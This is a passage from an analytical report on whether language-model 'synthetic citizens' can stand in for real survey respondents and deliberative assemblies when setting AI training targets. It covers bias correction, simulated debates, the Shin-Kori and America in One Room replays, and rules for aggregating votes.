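where λᵢ is the variance along the ith principal component of the answers. For 15 questions it is 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. If the questions formed five groups of three, with identical answers within each group and no relation between groups, it would be 5. The models' answers had about that many dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people. Random error in human answers probably widens the difference, since it makes them look less related than they are.

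The researchers estimated the typical answer for people who shared each set of facts. Synthetic answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. A synthetic citizen is therefore a better guide to what people of a certain kind usually think than one randomly chosen person of that kind. But a sample of real people would soon become a better guide as it grew, because their individual differences would average out, while the model's errors would remain.

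Synthetic citizens are poor guides to what a particular person thinks. Their answers correlated at only 0.28 or 0.26 with those of the people they were based on. The regression on the same 31 facts reached about 0.44, though it was trained on real answers. The paper concludes that synthetic respondents are suitable for exploring the direction of opinion, testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of the population, but not as substitutes for individuals. Agents built from long interviews do better, at least on questions close to what the person talked about.

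### Groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that language models which replace human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, making members of a group sound more alike than they are. The European results are consistent with flattening. Gemini preserved about a third of the variance among people with the same facts, and GPT-5-mini preserved less than a fifth.

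Flattening can also make the overall result look right by luck. Suppose the public is two groups of equal size, and a simulator always gives each group's most common answer. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other support a carbon tax, the true share is 50%. The simulator gives 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, which also averages 50%. If the second group's support is 55% instead, the true share is 57.5% and the simulator's is 100%. The error from flattening therefore depends on how opinion is split within each group, which may partly explain why published results are so mixed.

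Simulated differences between groups are also unreliable. Jang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played Democrats and Republicans in the usual way, it got the direction of the gap between them right on only 64% of questions. Their varied prompts raised this to 76%. *SimBench* found that models have more trouble with specific demographic groups than with whole populations. Shor and colleagues also report weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which advocates of synthetic respondents often cite as a strength.

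Simulations may be least accurate for minorities. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Singapore, simulations were more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Models can still reproduce broader patterns. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 67,201 people in 74 countries and reports that the models recovered most of the ways preferences vary with demographics, but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

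A developer could therefore use a synthetic public to form a first guess about how young and old people differ on a question, but not to measure the size of the difference. Reporting how each group voted, or giving a minority a veto over the target, requires real answers from members of those groups.

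## Can a small real survey correct a large simulated one?

A small survey of real people can correct a simulated poll on the questions in the survey. It can also improve the results on other questions if the developer chose the survey questions at random from the same list as the others. But the simulation often adds little to the real answers, so a developer should check whether it is worth using.

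### Noise and bias

Suppose 60% of the public prefers a carbon tax to a rise in interest rates, but a simulator's citizens choose the tax only half the time. A simulated poll then has two kinds of error. Sampling noise comes from the luck of which citizens the developer happens to draw, and it shrinks as the developer adds more. Bias is the gap between the simulator's own long-run average and the public's, here 10 points, and it stays the same however many citizens vote. The typical total error is

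√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

where b is the bias, p is the simulator's long-run share for the tax, and n is the number of synthetic citizens.

| Synthetic citizens | Noise (points) | Bias (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.4 | 10 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.0 |

With 10,000 synthetic citizens, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 51%, which looks precise but excludes the true value. Near an even split, a random sample of 25 real people also has a typical error of 10 points (√(0.25/25) = 0.1), so on this question the 10,000 synthetic citizens are about as accurate as 25 real ones. The mismatches in recent tests are typically 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, about the typical error of a random sample of four to six people.

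Training on many questions partly cancels the noise in single votes, but it doesn't remove bias. If the simulator rates technology too favorably, its answers to every training question about a new technology are skewed in the same direction, and the student model learns the error.

### How many people is a model worth?

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, which they revised in June 2026, turn this comparison into a measurement. They start with calibration questions, which real people have already answered, and have the model answer each one many times under different personas. For any number k, they take the first k simulated answers to a question and put an interval around their average. In the simplest version, for 95% confidence, the interval is

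average ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k)

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and C widens the interval to allow for bias. They use C = 2.

They then count how often the real average falls outside the interval. When k is small, the intervals are wide and rarely miss. As k grows, they narrow around the simulator's average and miss more often. The method picks the largest k for which the miss rate, at that k and every smaller one, stays within half the permitted rate, or 2.5% for 95% intervals. Huang and colleagues halve the rate because the real average also comes from a sample. An interval that misses the public's true average can still contain the sample average by chance, so up to about half the misses can go uncounted.

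For a new question, the developer generates exactly k answers and reports the interval. Dividing k by C estimates how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre with a fixed number of real people, where further calls only reach the same people again once everyone has answered.

They tested eight models on 385 American opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions, for which the models predicted how many pupils would answer correctly. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as the answers of 58 real people, followed by those of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-3.3-70B, which Mazeika and colleagues used to simulate citizens, ranked below all three, as did the newer GPT-5 mini. On the mathematics questions, every model was about as informative as 20 people or fewer.

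The figure of 58 is probably too high. The experiments used a more cautious interval than the one above, with an extra term for small samples. For GPT-4o, with k at about 116, that term alone adds 0.36 to each side of the average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A real sample of 58 people would normally have a margin of at most 0.26. Wider intervals miss the true average less often, which allows a larger k and makes the model look more valuable. The models may also have seen some of the Pew results in training, which could inflate the figure further.

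The method guarantees coverage only on average across questions, and only if the new question and the calibration questions are drawn at random from the same pool. Calibrating on Pew questions therefore doesn't guarantee coverage for questions about kayaks or asteroid strikes. The method also widens the interval to account for bias in the estimate but doesn't reduce that bias.

### Correcting one question with its own survey

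Prediction-powered inference does move the estimate. The developer surveys a random sample of people, has the simulator answer as each of them, and also has it answer as a much larger group from the same population. In the form given by Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, the corrected share is

H + λ(S_all − S_same)

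H is the share of surveyed people who choose the tax. S_same is the share among their synthetic counterparts, S_all is the share in the large synthetic group, and λ is the weight given to the simulator.

Suppose 58 of 100 real people choose the tax, compared with 47 of their simulated counterparts and 50% of 10,000 synthetic citizens. With λ = 1, the corrected share is 58 + (50 − 47) = 61%. The simulator's bias is in both synthetic shares, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 3-point difference is weak evidence that the 100 people were slightly less favourable to the tax than the population as a whole.

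How much that hint is worth depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their counterparts. With the best λ and a very large synthetic group, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the variance of people's answers and n is the number surveyed. A correlation of 0.9 would make 100 people as informative as 526, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them as informative as 133. But the synthetic Europeans in *Answering the persona, not the person* reached only 0.28 at best, and the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested averaged 0.20. At those levels, 100 people become worth 109 or 104. Recruiting nine more people would be simpler.

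A weak simulator can make the estimate less precise if λ is too large. If real and synthetic answers vary equally and correlate at 0.28, setting λ = 1 makes the variance 44% larger than it would be without the simulator. The best λ in this case is 0.28, which gives a corrected share of 58.8% in the example.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes this kind of combination for social science. It treats human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka) likewise treats predictions as extra measurements within an experiment on people, and calls silicon sampling on its own unreliable.

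The method produces estimates only for questions that real people were asked, so it needs no assumptions about other questions. Asking even 20 people about each of the 6,373 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues probably used would require 127,460 answers.

Emmenegger and colleagues try to reduce that number by learning from related questions. In their case study, 5,760 people gave 14,400 judgments on whether a language model's answers to election questions changed in substance when the user stated a race or party. The judgments covered 72 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers used the other 71 to learn a curve that converts a model's scores into human ones, then corrected the result with that comparison's own human judgments. The resulting confidence intervals were narrower than those from standard prediction-powered inference.

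But they also prove that, once the developer has tuned λ, only a curved adjustment can help in large samples, because λ already accounts for any straight-line one. A vote for A or B has only two values, and a straight line can connect any two points, so a curve adds nothing. For a curve to help, the simulator would have to give a probability for each citizen instead of a vote. The developer also can't just average the corrections from other questions and apply them to a new one, since that introduces bias whenever the simulator's errors differ between questions.

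### Reweighting the synthetic citizens

A small real survey can correct simulated answers to questions it didn't ask only if the simulation's errors follow some pattern. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) looks for that pattern in the mix of simulated citizens and gives some of them more weight than others. If half of a synthetic public supports a carbon tax and the real figure is 60%, counting each supporter as 1.2 people and each opponent as 0.8 raises simulated support to 60%. With many questions, the weights have to fit all the real percentages at once. The developer can then apply the same weights to questions the survey left out.

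Their system first generates up to 300 varied agents. It measures which kinds of description produce the most disagreement and writes more of those, then adds special descriptions for questions on which the agents agree too much. A regression then weights the agents so that their combined answers come close to the survey's results. A penalty in the regression sets many weights to zero, leaving a small group of agents. The method needs only the percentages for each survey question, not individual records.

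Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 Pew surveys, fitting the weights on 85% of the questions in each and predicting the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points per answer option. When they applied the same weighting to personas from PERSONA, the census-based collection by Castricato and colleagues, the error was about 17 points. In a separate test on one science survey, weighting reduced the error from about 18 points with a simple average to about 9.

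The weights have no demographic meaning. An agent described as a bus driver may get a large weight because his answers help fit the totals, whether or not real bus drivers would answer that way. Agents written for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong's answers predicted Hong Kong better on average than agents written for Hong Kong. But the local agents more often did better on questions where the two places really differed.

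Reweighting also can't correct a unanimous answer. When practically every synthetic Singaporean agreed that immigration fills important jobs, no set of positive weights that add up to 100% could have produced the real, more divided result. The method assumes that weights fitted to some questions also work for others, and Wang and colleagues claim this only for unseen questions within the same survey. A developer would therefore need real vote shares for pairs from its own list, and the same synthetic citizens to judge every pair. Mazeika and colleagues drew a new panel each time, so their votes can't be reweighted.

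### One correction for many questions

Kambhatla and colleagues correct the simulated percentages rather than the simulated citizens. They use questions with survey data to fit a regression that predicts real shares from simulated ones, then apply it to each new question separately. If simulated shares of 95% usually correspond to real shares of 70%, the regression will lower a simulated share of 95% on a new question. This assumes that a given simulated share is wrong in the same way whatever the subject.

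This raised their measure of agreement with surveys by 16.3% on average, and one to ten complete examples were often enough. Most of the improvement came from the worst inputs. Averaged over five models, agreement rose from 64.0% to 84.6% when the models had answered as single respondents, but only from 80.1% to 85.1% when they had stated percentages directly. Some groups lost accuracy. Average agreement fell from 86.2% to 84.1% for Northern Europeans, while it rose from 80.6% to 89.4% for West Africans.

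Part of the improvement may come from the regression ignoring the simulator. On the World Values Survey, with no demographics in the prompt, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method got exactly the same score, 80.3%. That would happen if the regression had learned to predict the same shares for every question, which would also explain why a handful of examples is enough. Such a constant prediction can score well on a survey but would be useless as a set of training labels.

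A stricter limit applies to pairs of outcomes. Which outcome is called A is arbitrary, so a correction that turns 95% into 70% must also turn 5% into 30%, and it must leave 50% at 50%. If a higher simulated share always gives a higher corrected share, the correction can shrink an exaggerated majority but can't reverse a wrong one. In the carbon tax example, the simulated 50% would remain 50%.

### Which pairs should people judge?

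Before simulating an assembly, a developer should check whether real people could judge enough pairs. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly cast 76,476 votes. About 1,530 people could cast as many if each judged 50 pairs. At one minute per pair and the roughly $9 an hour that Emmenegger and colleagues paid, wages would come to about $11,500, although a representative sample would cost more. Simulation makes more sense when the list of pairs is much longer or keeps changing.

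If the developer does simulate, testing on a convenient set of pairs isn't enough. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post, argues that success on some tasks is not sufficient evidence of success on related ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a replication of 156 experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that researchers had found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A test limited to effects found in people would have missed these false effects.

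Hullman and colleagues describe a remedy in which researchers define the full set of cases in advance and ask people to judge a random sample of them. The researchers use one part of the sample to choose the method and the other to measure its accuracy. The accuracy estimate is then valid for the whole set even if the model has memorised some answers. This approach suits a list of outcomes well, because the developer can write down every pair of outcomes.

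With 373 outcomes, a simple random draw of 500 pairs would leave out about 25 of them. Shuffling the list and pairing neighbours is better because it gives 186 pairs and omits only one outcome, while every pair still has the same chance of selection. Three shuffles give 558 pairs, and 1,000 people judging 50 pairs each could provide about 90 votes per pair, with a typical error of about five percentage points. The developer could use two of the shuffles to fit a correction and the third to test it.

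The correction should probably apply to the utilities of outcomes instead of to percentages. If people consistently rank new technologies lower than the simulator predicts, the developer can lower the utilities of those outcomes. This changes the result for every pair that contains them and can reverse a wrong majority. The correction assumes that the simulator's error for an outcome is about the same whatever the alternative. None of these studies tested that assumption on pairs of outcomes, but the third shuffle would test it.

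Any remaining budget should go to pairs where a mistake is likely or would be serious, such as pairs whose corrected share is close to 50%, pairs on which two simulators disagree, and choices between lives. The developer can use the real vote share as the label for these pairs, but must leave them out of the accuracy test because they are not typical of the list. They should not replace the random sample, because a simulator can also be wrong about a landslide, as one was on the Korean question about climate technology.

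Each correction applies to one simulator, one prompt and one period. Updating the simulator can change its answers, and Kambhatla and colleagues warn that old survey data may no longer reflect current opinion. The developer therefore has to repeat at least the random part of the survey whenever the simulator changes. New human answers matter even more if the student later becomes the simulator.

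## Can synthetic citizens deliberate?

Corrections like these bring a simulated poll closer to what the public thinks now, but a citizens' assembly aims to find out what people would think after hearing evidence and talking to one another. Synthetic citizens can produce a convincing transcript of such a conversation. But when researchers compared them with real publics that had deliberated, the synthetic citizens didn't change their minds as people did. Much of the change in the synthetic citizens' views also happened when they couldn't see one another's arguments.

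### What a simulation must reproduce

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by a team at two South Korean universities, sets two conditions for a simulation that claims to represent a particular public. Its members must start with that public's opinions, including the differences between groups. They must also respond to one another, so that what they hear affects what they conclude. A developer who wants to train on the result also needs the members' opinions to change in the same direction and by about the same amount as the public's would.

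A simulation can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose 40% of the public supports a carbon tax and a real assembly would raise that to 55%. A simulated assembly that starts at 70% and falls to 55% reaches the right answer only because two errors cancelled out, and the developer can't count on that happening with the next question.

### Starting opinions

In the Korean team's survey test, GPT-6-sol used 640 personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. When the researchers compared each demographic group with the same group in the real surveys, the average gap was 29 percentage points, and every group had an average gap of at least 21 points.

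The synthetic answers were far too uniform. Almost every persona put flexible work for parents ahead of higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of personas preferred tax breaks to cash support for families, compared with 56% of real respondents.

The personas also got the differences between groups wrong, so an assembly of them would begin with the wrong people on each side. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. They did no better in the 39 comparisons where the real difference was larger than five points, matching its direction 14 times and reversing it 19 times.

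GPT-6-sol was still 31 points off on average when the researchers gave it the original questionnaire, which had offered real respondents five to nine options on most questions, so the two-way choice does not seem to explain the error. On three questions from that version, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way. The other five models did no better than chance on the direction of group differences, and their average gaps ranged from 23 to 31 points.

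### Debating and writing alone

Each simulated debate had six personas, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona spoke once, in two to four sentences, after reading everything said so far. Each persona also answered the question privately before the debate and after each round, and these answers never entered the discussion.

The transcripts look like deliberation. Two other language models classified 70% of GPT-6-sol's turns in the first round, and 94% in the third, as engaging with a specific earlier point. By the end, the average speaker had given about four distinct reasons, and 76% of speakers had given reasons for both sides. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of debaters changed sides.

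The researchers then repeated the exercise with each persona isolated, so that it saw only its own earlier turns. Each persona spoke three times and answered the same private questions. Every room started with three of its six personas supporting the first position. The table shows how many supported it at the end, averaged over GPT-6-sol's rooms.

| First position | After debate | After writing alone |
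|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax breaks before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans before priority housing for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

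Some of this movement probably comes from how the researchers filled the rooms. On most of these questions, a large majority of the 640 personas took one side, so the three in each room from the other side held unusual opinions, which tend to change when the question is asked again. But asking the same personas again without letting them speak changed only 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the movement seems to occur only when personas write out an argument, whether or not they read anyone else's.

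The control shows that a change of position after a debate isn't evidence that the debate caused it. It doesn't prove that the agents' reasoning was worthless, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone.

The other speakers did have some influence, which the averages partly hide. Individual GPT-6-sol rooms differed between debate and writing alone by 0.32 agents more than two runs of writing alone differed from each other. On the question about penalties, the only one that initially divided the personas fairly evenly, this extra difference was 1.2 agents. Of the six models, only Qwen-3.8-flash showed a clear overall difference between the two conditions, and it was less than half an agent per room.

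A room's initial preferences often had little effect on its final ones. In one set of rooms, all six GPT-6-luna personas initially preferred a better school curriculum to more childcare support, but after three rounds all six preferred childcare support.

The researchers also prevented most changes of side by adding one line that reminded each persona of its own position in the first round. The share of debaters who switched fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6-sol, and from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15% in the other five models. Deleting a persona's own statements before the private question restored some of the switching, so the personas appear to be staying consistent with what they have already written. A developer can therefore get an assembly in which about half the members change their minds or one in which hardly any do, and neither result is much evidence about the public.

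A reader couldn't see the difference in the transcripts. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for rooms with normal movement, and the judges found that a larger share of turns in the unmoved rooms engaged with earlier points. These scores are rough, and two of the researchers who graded a sample of turns by hand often disagreed with each other. But the scores don't suggest that better discussions affect participants more.

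### Where simulated debaters end up

Researchers had already noticed that simulated debaters tend to drift towards the model's own stance. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had models argue as Republicans and Democrats about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. To measure the model's default view, they gave a third debater only the instruction "You are an American". All three regularly rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10.

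The third debater's ratings hardly moved, while the partisans' ratings moved towards the third debater's, mostly in the first round. On three of the four topics the default view was close to the Democratic one, so the Republicans shifted more than the Democrats. The partisans still drifted when the researchers removed the third debater, and even Republicans who talked only to other Republicans became more moderate. By contrast, in a 2023 experiment by Hobolt and colleagues, discussion among like-minded British voters increased polarisation.

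Taubenfeld and colleagues then kept the same personas but fine-tuned the model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, and ran the debates again. Every debater, including the Democrat, shifted in the Republican direction. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on the underlying model and not just on the personas.

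The models in that study are now old, and simulated debaters don't always drift towards the middle. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican played by Llama 3.2 also moved towards a neutral debater on climate change, but on some topics members of the same party reinforced one another's views.

In the Korean results, the model's stance also depended on the persona it was given. GPT-6-sol preferred climate adaptation to energy transition 1% of the time without a persona, 19% of the time as an unspecified Korean citizen, and 97% of the time as one of the 640 detailed personas. The debates ended almost unanimously for adaptation. The debaters therefore converged on the answer the model gives for most of its citizens, which can be the opposite of the one it gives without a persona, so a developer can't predict the direction of drift by asking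 the model for its opinion.

### Replaying the Shin-Kori poll

The Korean team also replayed the 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The poll's organisers had released individual records from the first survey, so the researchers could build 498 synthetic citizens per model from real respondents. Each persona consisted of an age, sex, province, occupation and party. The sample matched the real panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age.

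The synthetic citizens answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, out of those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
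| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel stayed near 59% and recommended resuming construction. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting it, although GPT-4.1-mini's was so narrow that it amounts to a tie. A government that relied on any of them would probably have cancelled the reactors.

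The real percentage held steady even though many panel members made up their minds. At the first survey 35.8% of the panel was undecided, and at the last only 3.3% was. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The undecided split in roughly the same proportion as those who had already chosen. A simulation that forces every citizen to take a side from the start can't show undecided citizens making up their minds. When the researchers allowed an undecided answer, between 11% and 67% of synthetic citizens chose it at first, depending on the model.

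The simulations went wrong at different stages. Qwen and DeepSeek had the starting opinions furthest from the panel's, one too favourable to the reactors and the other too hostile. Claude-Haiku started fairly close to the panel, then moved 17 points towards halting after reading the summaries. GPT-6-luna started 12.5 points too favourable to the reactors and came within four points of the panel after the summaries, but the discussion moved it another 18 points towards halting. In three models the discussion changed the result by less than four points, much as in the real panel, but they were already on the wrong side before it began.

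Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than on the eight survey questions, perhaps because these personas included political party. However, their estimates of support in each group were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The researchers tried telling each synthetic citizen the real respondent's initial answer. This brought the final results closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but mostly because the models accepted the side they were given. When that side conflicted with the view synthetic citizens had reached on their own, 88% to 100% of them ended up taking the side in the prompt.

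A further test helps explain why discussion added so little. Each synthetic citizen read one argument against its current position, with or without a label naming the source. When the label described the argument as the citizen's own last statement, 93% of GPT-6-sol's citizens switched sides. The share was 75% with no label, 34% when the source was an expert, and 18% when it was another participant. In all six models, citizens gave an argument less weight when it came from another participant than when it had no source, which is a drawback for deliberation.

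Memory of the real outcome doesn't explain these results. All six models had learned that the panel recommended resuming construction, but they still reached the opposite conclusion. Giving the reactors an invented name moved no model's result more than two points closer to the panel's.

The simulated event was much less thorough than the real one, which included three days of expert presentations, questions and moderated discussion. Each summary had about 340 Korean characters, and no synthetic citizen spoke more than 12 sentences. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, so the shift towards halting in five of the six models may partly reflect their choice of points. The case for halting mentions Fukushima, a recent earthquake and 3.8 million people living nearby, while much of the case for resuming concerns costs. A fairer replay would use the original briefing booklet and richer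 personas. Longer discussions wouldn't necessarily help, given how little the synthetic citizens listened to one another in the short ones.

### America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026) found a similar problem with the effect of information in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, which used data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. They built a persona for each participant from 13 facts, including party, age and income. Five models answered the survey questions as these personas, then answered them again in a new prompt that included balanced briefing material like the participants'.

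The main results come from five statements about "those people", such as "They are not thinking clearly." Participants understood "those people" to mean the other party's supporters, and rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab treat a higher average as greater hostility.

| | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
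| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Real participants became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. DeepSeek's personas hardly changed. The other three models' personas also became less hostile, but by five to seven times too much, according to Wali and Tayyab. One of those three was the model Mazeika and colleagues used to simulate citizens.

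The factor of 6.5 is too high because the average counts agreement with any of the five statements as hostility. One of them is friendly, saying that the other side has good reasons for its views, and real participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points. Reversing that statement's scale makes the human change −0.62 and Gemini's −1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two. GPT-5.1's change becomes +0.53, so it still moved the wrong way.

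Wali and Tayyab call their explanation "self-sycophancy". They argue that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing, whereas ordinary sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. Their evidence is a test that replaced "those people" with the name of a party. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the opposing party (+0.24) and much less hostile to their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less hostile to the opposing party (−0.34) and more hostile to their own (+0.42), which is odd because Wali and Tayyab describe Gemini as favouring the persona's own party.

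Naming the party also reduced Gemini's change towards the other side from −1.36 to −0.34, which is close to the human figure. This suggests that part of the original error came from the vague phrase "those people" rather than a failure to reason. However, the second test left out independents.

In another control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, and the comparison supports that. But the unrelated articles also reduced simulated hostility by more than the real event reduced hostility among people, which makes the results harder to interpret. Any long text may change the answers, so a developer who measures opinions before and after a briefing needs an irrelevant briefing as a control.

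The comparison was also uneven because the real participants discussed the issues in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the personas in the main test only read. When Wali and Tayyab added comments from simulated participants, GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. Three of the models played only 100 personas each. In both this study and the Korean one, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so current models might do better with it on.

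For a target utility, the policy questions matter more than participants' opinions of the other party. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 policy questions. Wali and Tayyab recommend first holding a small deliberative poll with real people on the subject and rejecting any model that reverses its results. That is sensible, but it requires the developer to organise the kind of event that simulation was meant to replace.

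### Finding arguments instead of predicting conclusions

Advocates of simulated deliberation mostly propose other uses for it. A trainee facilitator could practise on a simulated group and rerun the meeting after a mistake. Officials facing a new epidemic could generate a draft list of trade-offs within minutes and send it to the affected communities for comment. A class of students who all agree could hear an opinion that none of them holds. In each case people still make the judgment, and the simulation's percentages don't have to be accurate.

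*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for simulating deliberation. Users create synthetic citizens, often based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, and choose who sees whose answers. The citizens can reply in isolation, debate in pairs or revise one another's drafts, and a moderator model can combine the results.

In the most successful experiment, ten simulated conservatives said what they would want from a solar panel company, and GPT-4o turned their replies into a product description. In 88% of 300 comparisons, real conservatives chose this description over one that GPT-4o wrote directly. In pilot tests, the direct method produced clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran, while the simulated conservatives brought up practical concerns such as rural weather.

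In the other two experiments, three simulated liberals criticised a draft, and a model then revised it. Real liberals preferred the revised version in 69% of comparisons about a charter school and 66% about a homeless shelter.

These results matter because real members of the audience judged the output, a check that most simulated assemblies lack. However, the experiments had only 20 participants each, and none compared the personas with critics who had no persona, so some of the improvement may come simply from revising a draft. The solar panel experiment also involved no discussion, since the ten conservatives never saw one another's replies.

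Ashkinaze and colleagues say that their system takes inspiration from human deliberation but doesn't replace it, and that how accurate a persona must be depends on its use. The Korean findings fit this view. The simulated debates failed to predict the panel's conclusion but produced varied reasons on both sides, and the Korean team suggests using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments for people to examine.

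That use needs its own test, because a long list of arguments can still leave out the ones that matter to people the model portrays badly. The Korean surveys measured opinions, not reasons, so they can't show which arguments were missing. In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri tests this more directly by modelling patterns of reasoning from real citizens' assemblies and checking whether language models can reproduce them.

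A developer could already use simulated debates to prepare for a real vote. For each contested pair of outcomes, synthetic citizens would draft the arguments on both sides, and people from the groups concerned would correct the drafts and add what was missing. Real participants would read the revised arguments before voting, and their votes would become the labels.

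## How do many citizens' preferences become one target?

After collecting votes from real people or synthetic citizens, the developer needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning those votes into one target. Common rules can produce opposite targets from the same public, even when every vote is accurate. Mazeika and colleagues used the vote share, which is the easiest to collect but doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

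### Five rules and one disagreement

Suppose 100 citizens assign values to two outcomes, a carbon tax and a rise in interest rates. Sixty value the tax at 0.55 and the rate rise at 0.45, so they slightly prefer the tax. The other forty value the tax at 0.1 and the rate rise at 0.9, so they strongly prefer the rate rise.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The outcome with more votes gets the whole label | A | One vote per citizen |
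| Vote share | The label is the fraction who chose A | A, 0.60 | One vote per citizen |
| Mean utility | Average each outcome's utility over all citizens | B, 0.63 to 0.37 | Every citizen's utilities, on a common scale |
| Borda count | Average the vote shares an outcome wins against each of the others | A, 0.60 to 0.40 | Votes on each outcome against many others |
| Maximin | Choose the outcome that is better for whoever it suits least | B, 0.45 to 0.10 | As for mean utility, with no citizen badly measured |

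With only two outcomes, the Borda count is the same as the vote share. The majority label and the vote share both favour the tax, but the majority label trains the student to pick it every time, while the vote share trains the student to pick it 60% of the time.

A single vote shows which outcome a citizen prefers but not by how much. To estimate a citizen's utilities, the developer needs that citizen's answers to many questions, but the simulated assembly drew a new panel of six for each question. With the same 76,476 votes, each member of a fixed panel of six could have answered all 12,746 questions. A fixed panel of 100 would have needed about 1.27 million votes.

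### Comparing one citizen's utilities with another's

B has the higher mean utility because the forty citizens who prefer it have a gap of 0.8 between the outcomes, while the sixty who prefer A have a gap of only 0.1. This comparison assumes that a tenth of a point means the same to everyone. But a fitted utility has no natural zero or unit, so the developer could just as well rescale each citizen's utilities to run from 0 for the worse outcome to 1 for the better one. The sixty then value A at 1 and B at 0, and the forty the reverse. A now has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.40. The outcomes tie under maximin after this rescaling, because each gives somebody 0.

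The original numbers could have come from rescaling a longer list of outcomes in the same way. If that list also contains an asteroid strike and the end of world poverty, those may be everyone's 0 and 1, with the tax and the rate rise somewhere between. Removing those two outcomes and rescaling would then change the winner from B to A, although nobody's opinion has changed.

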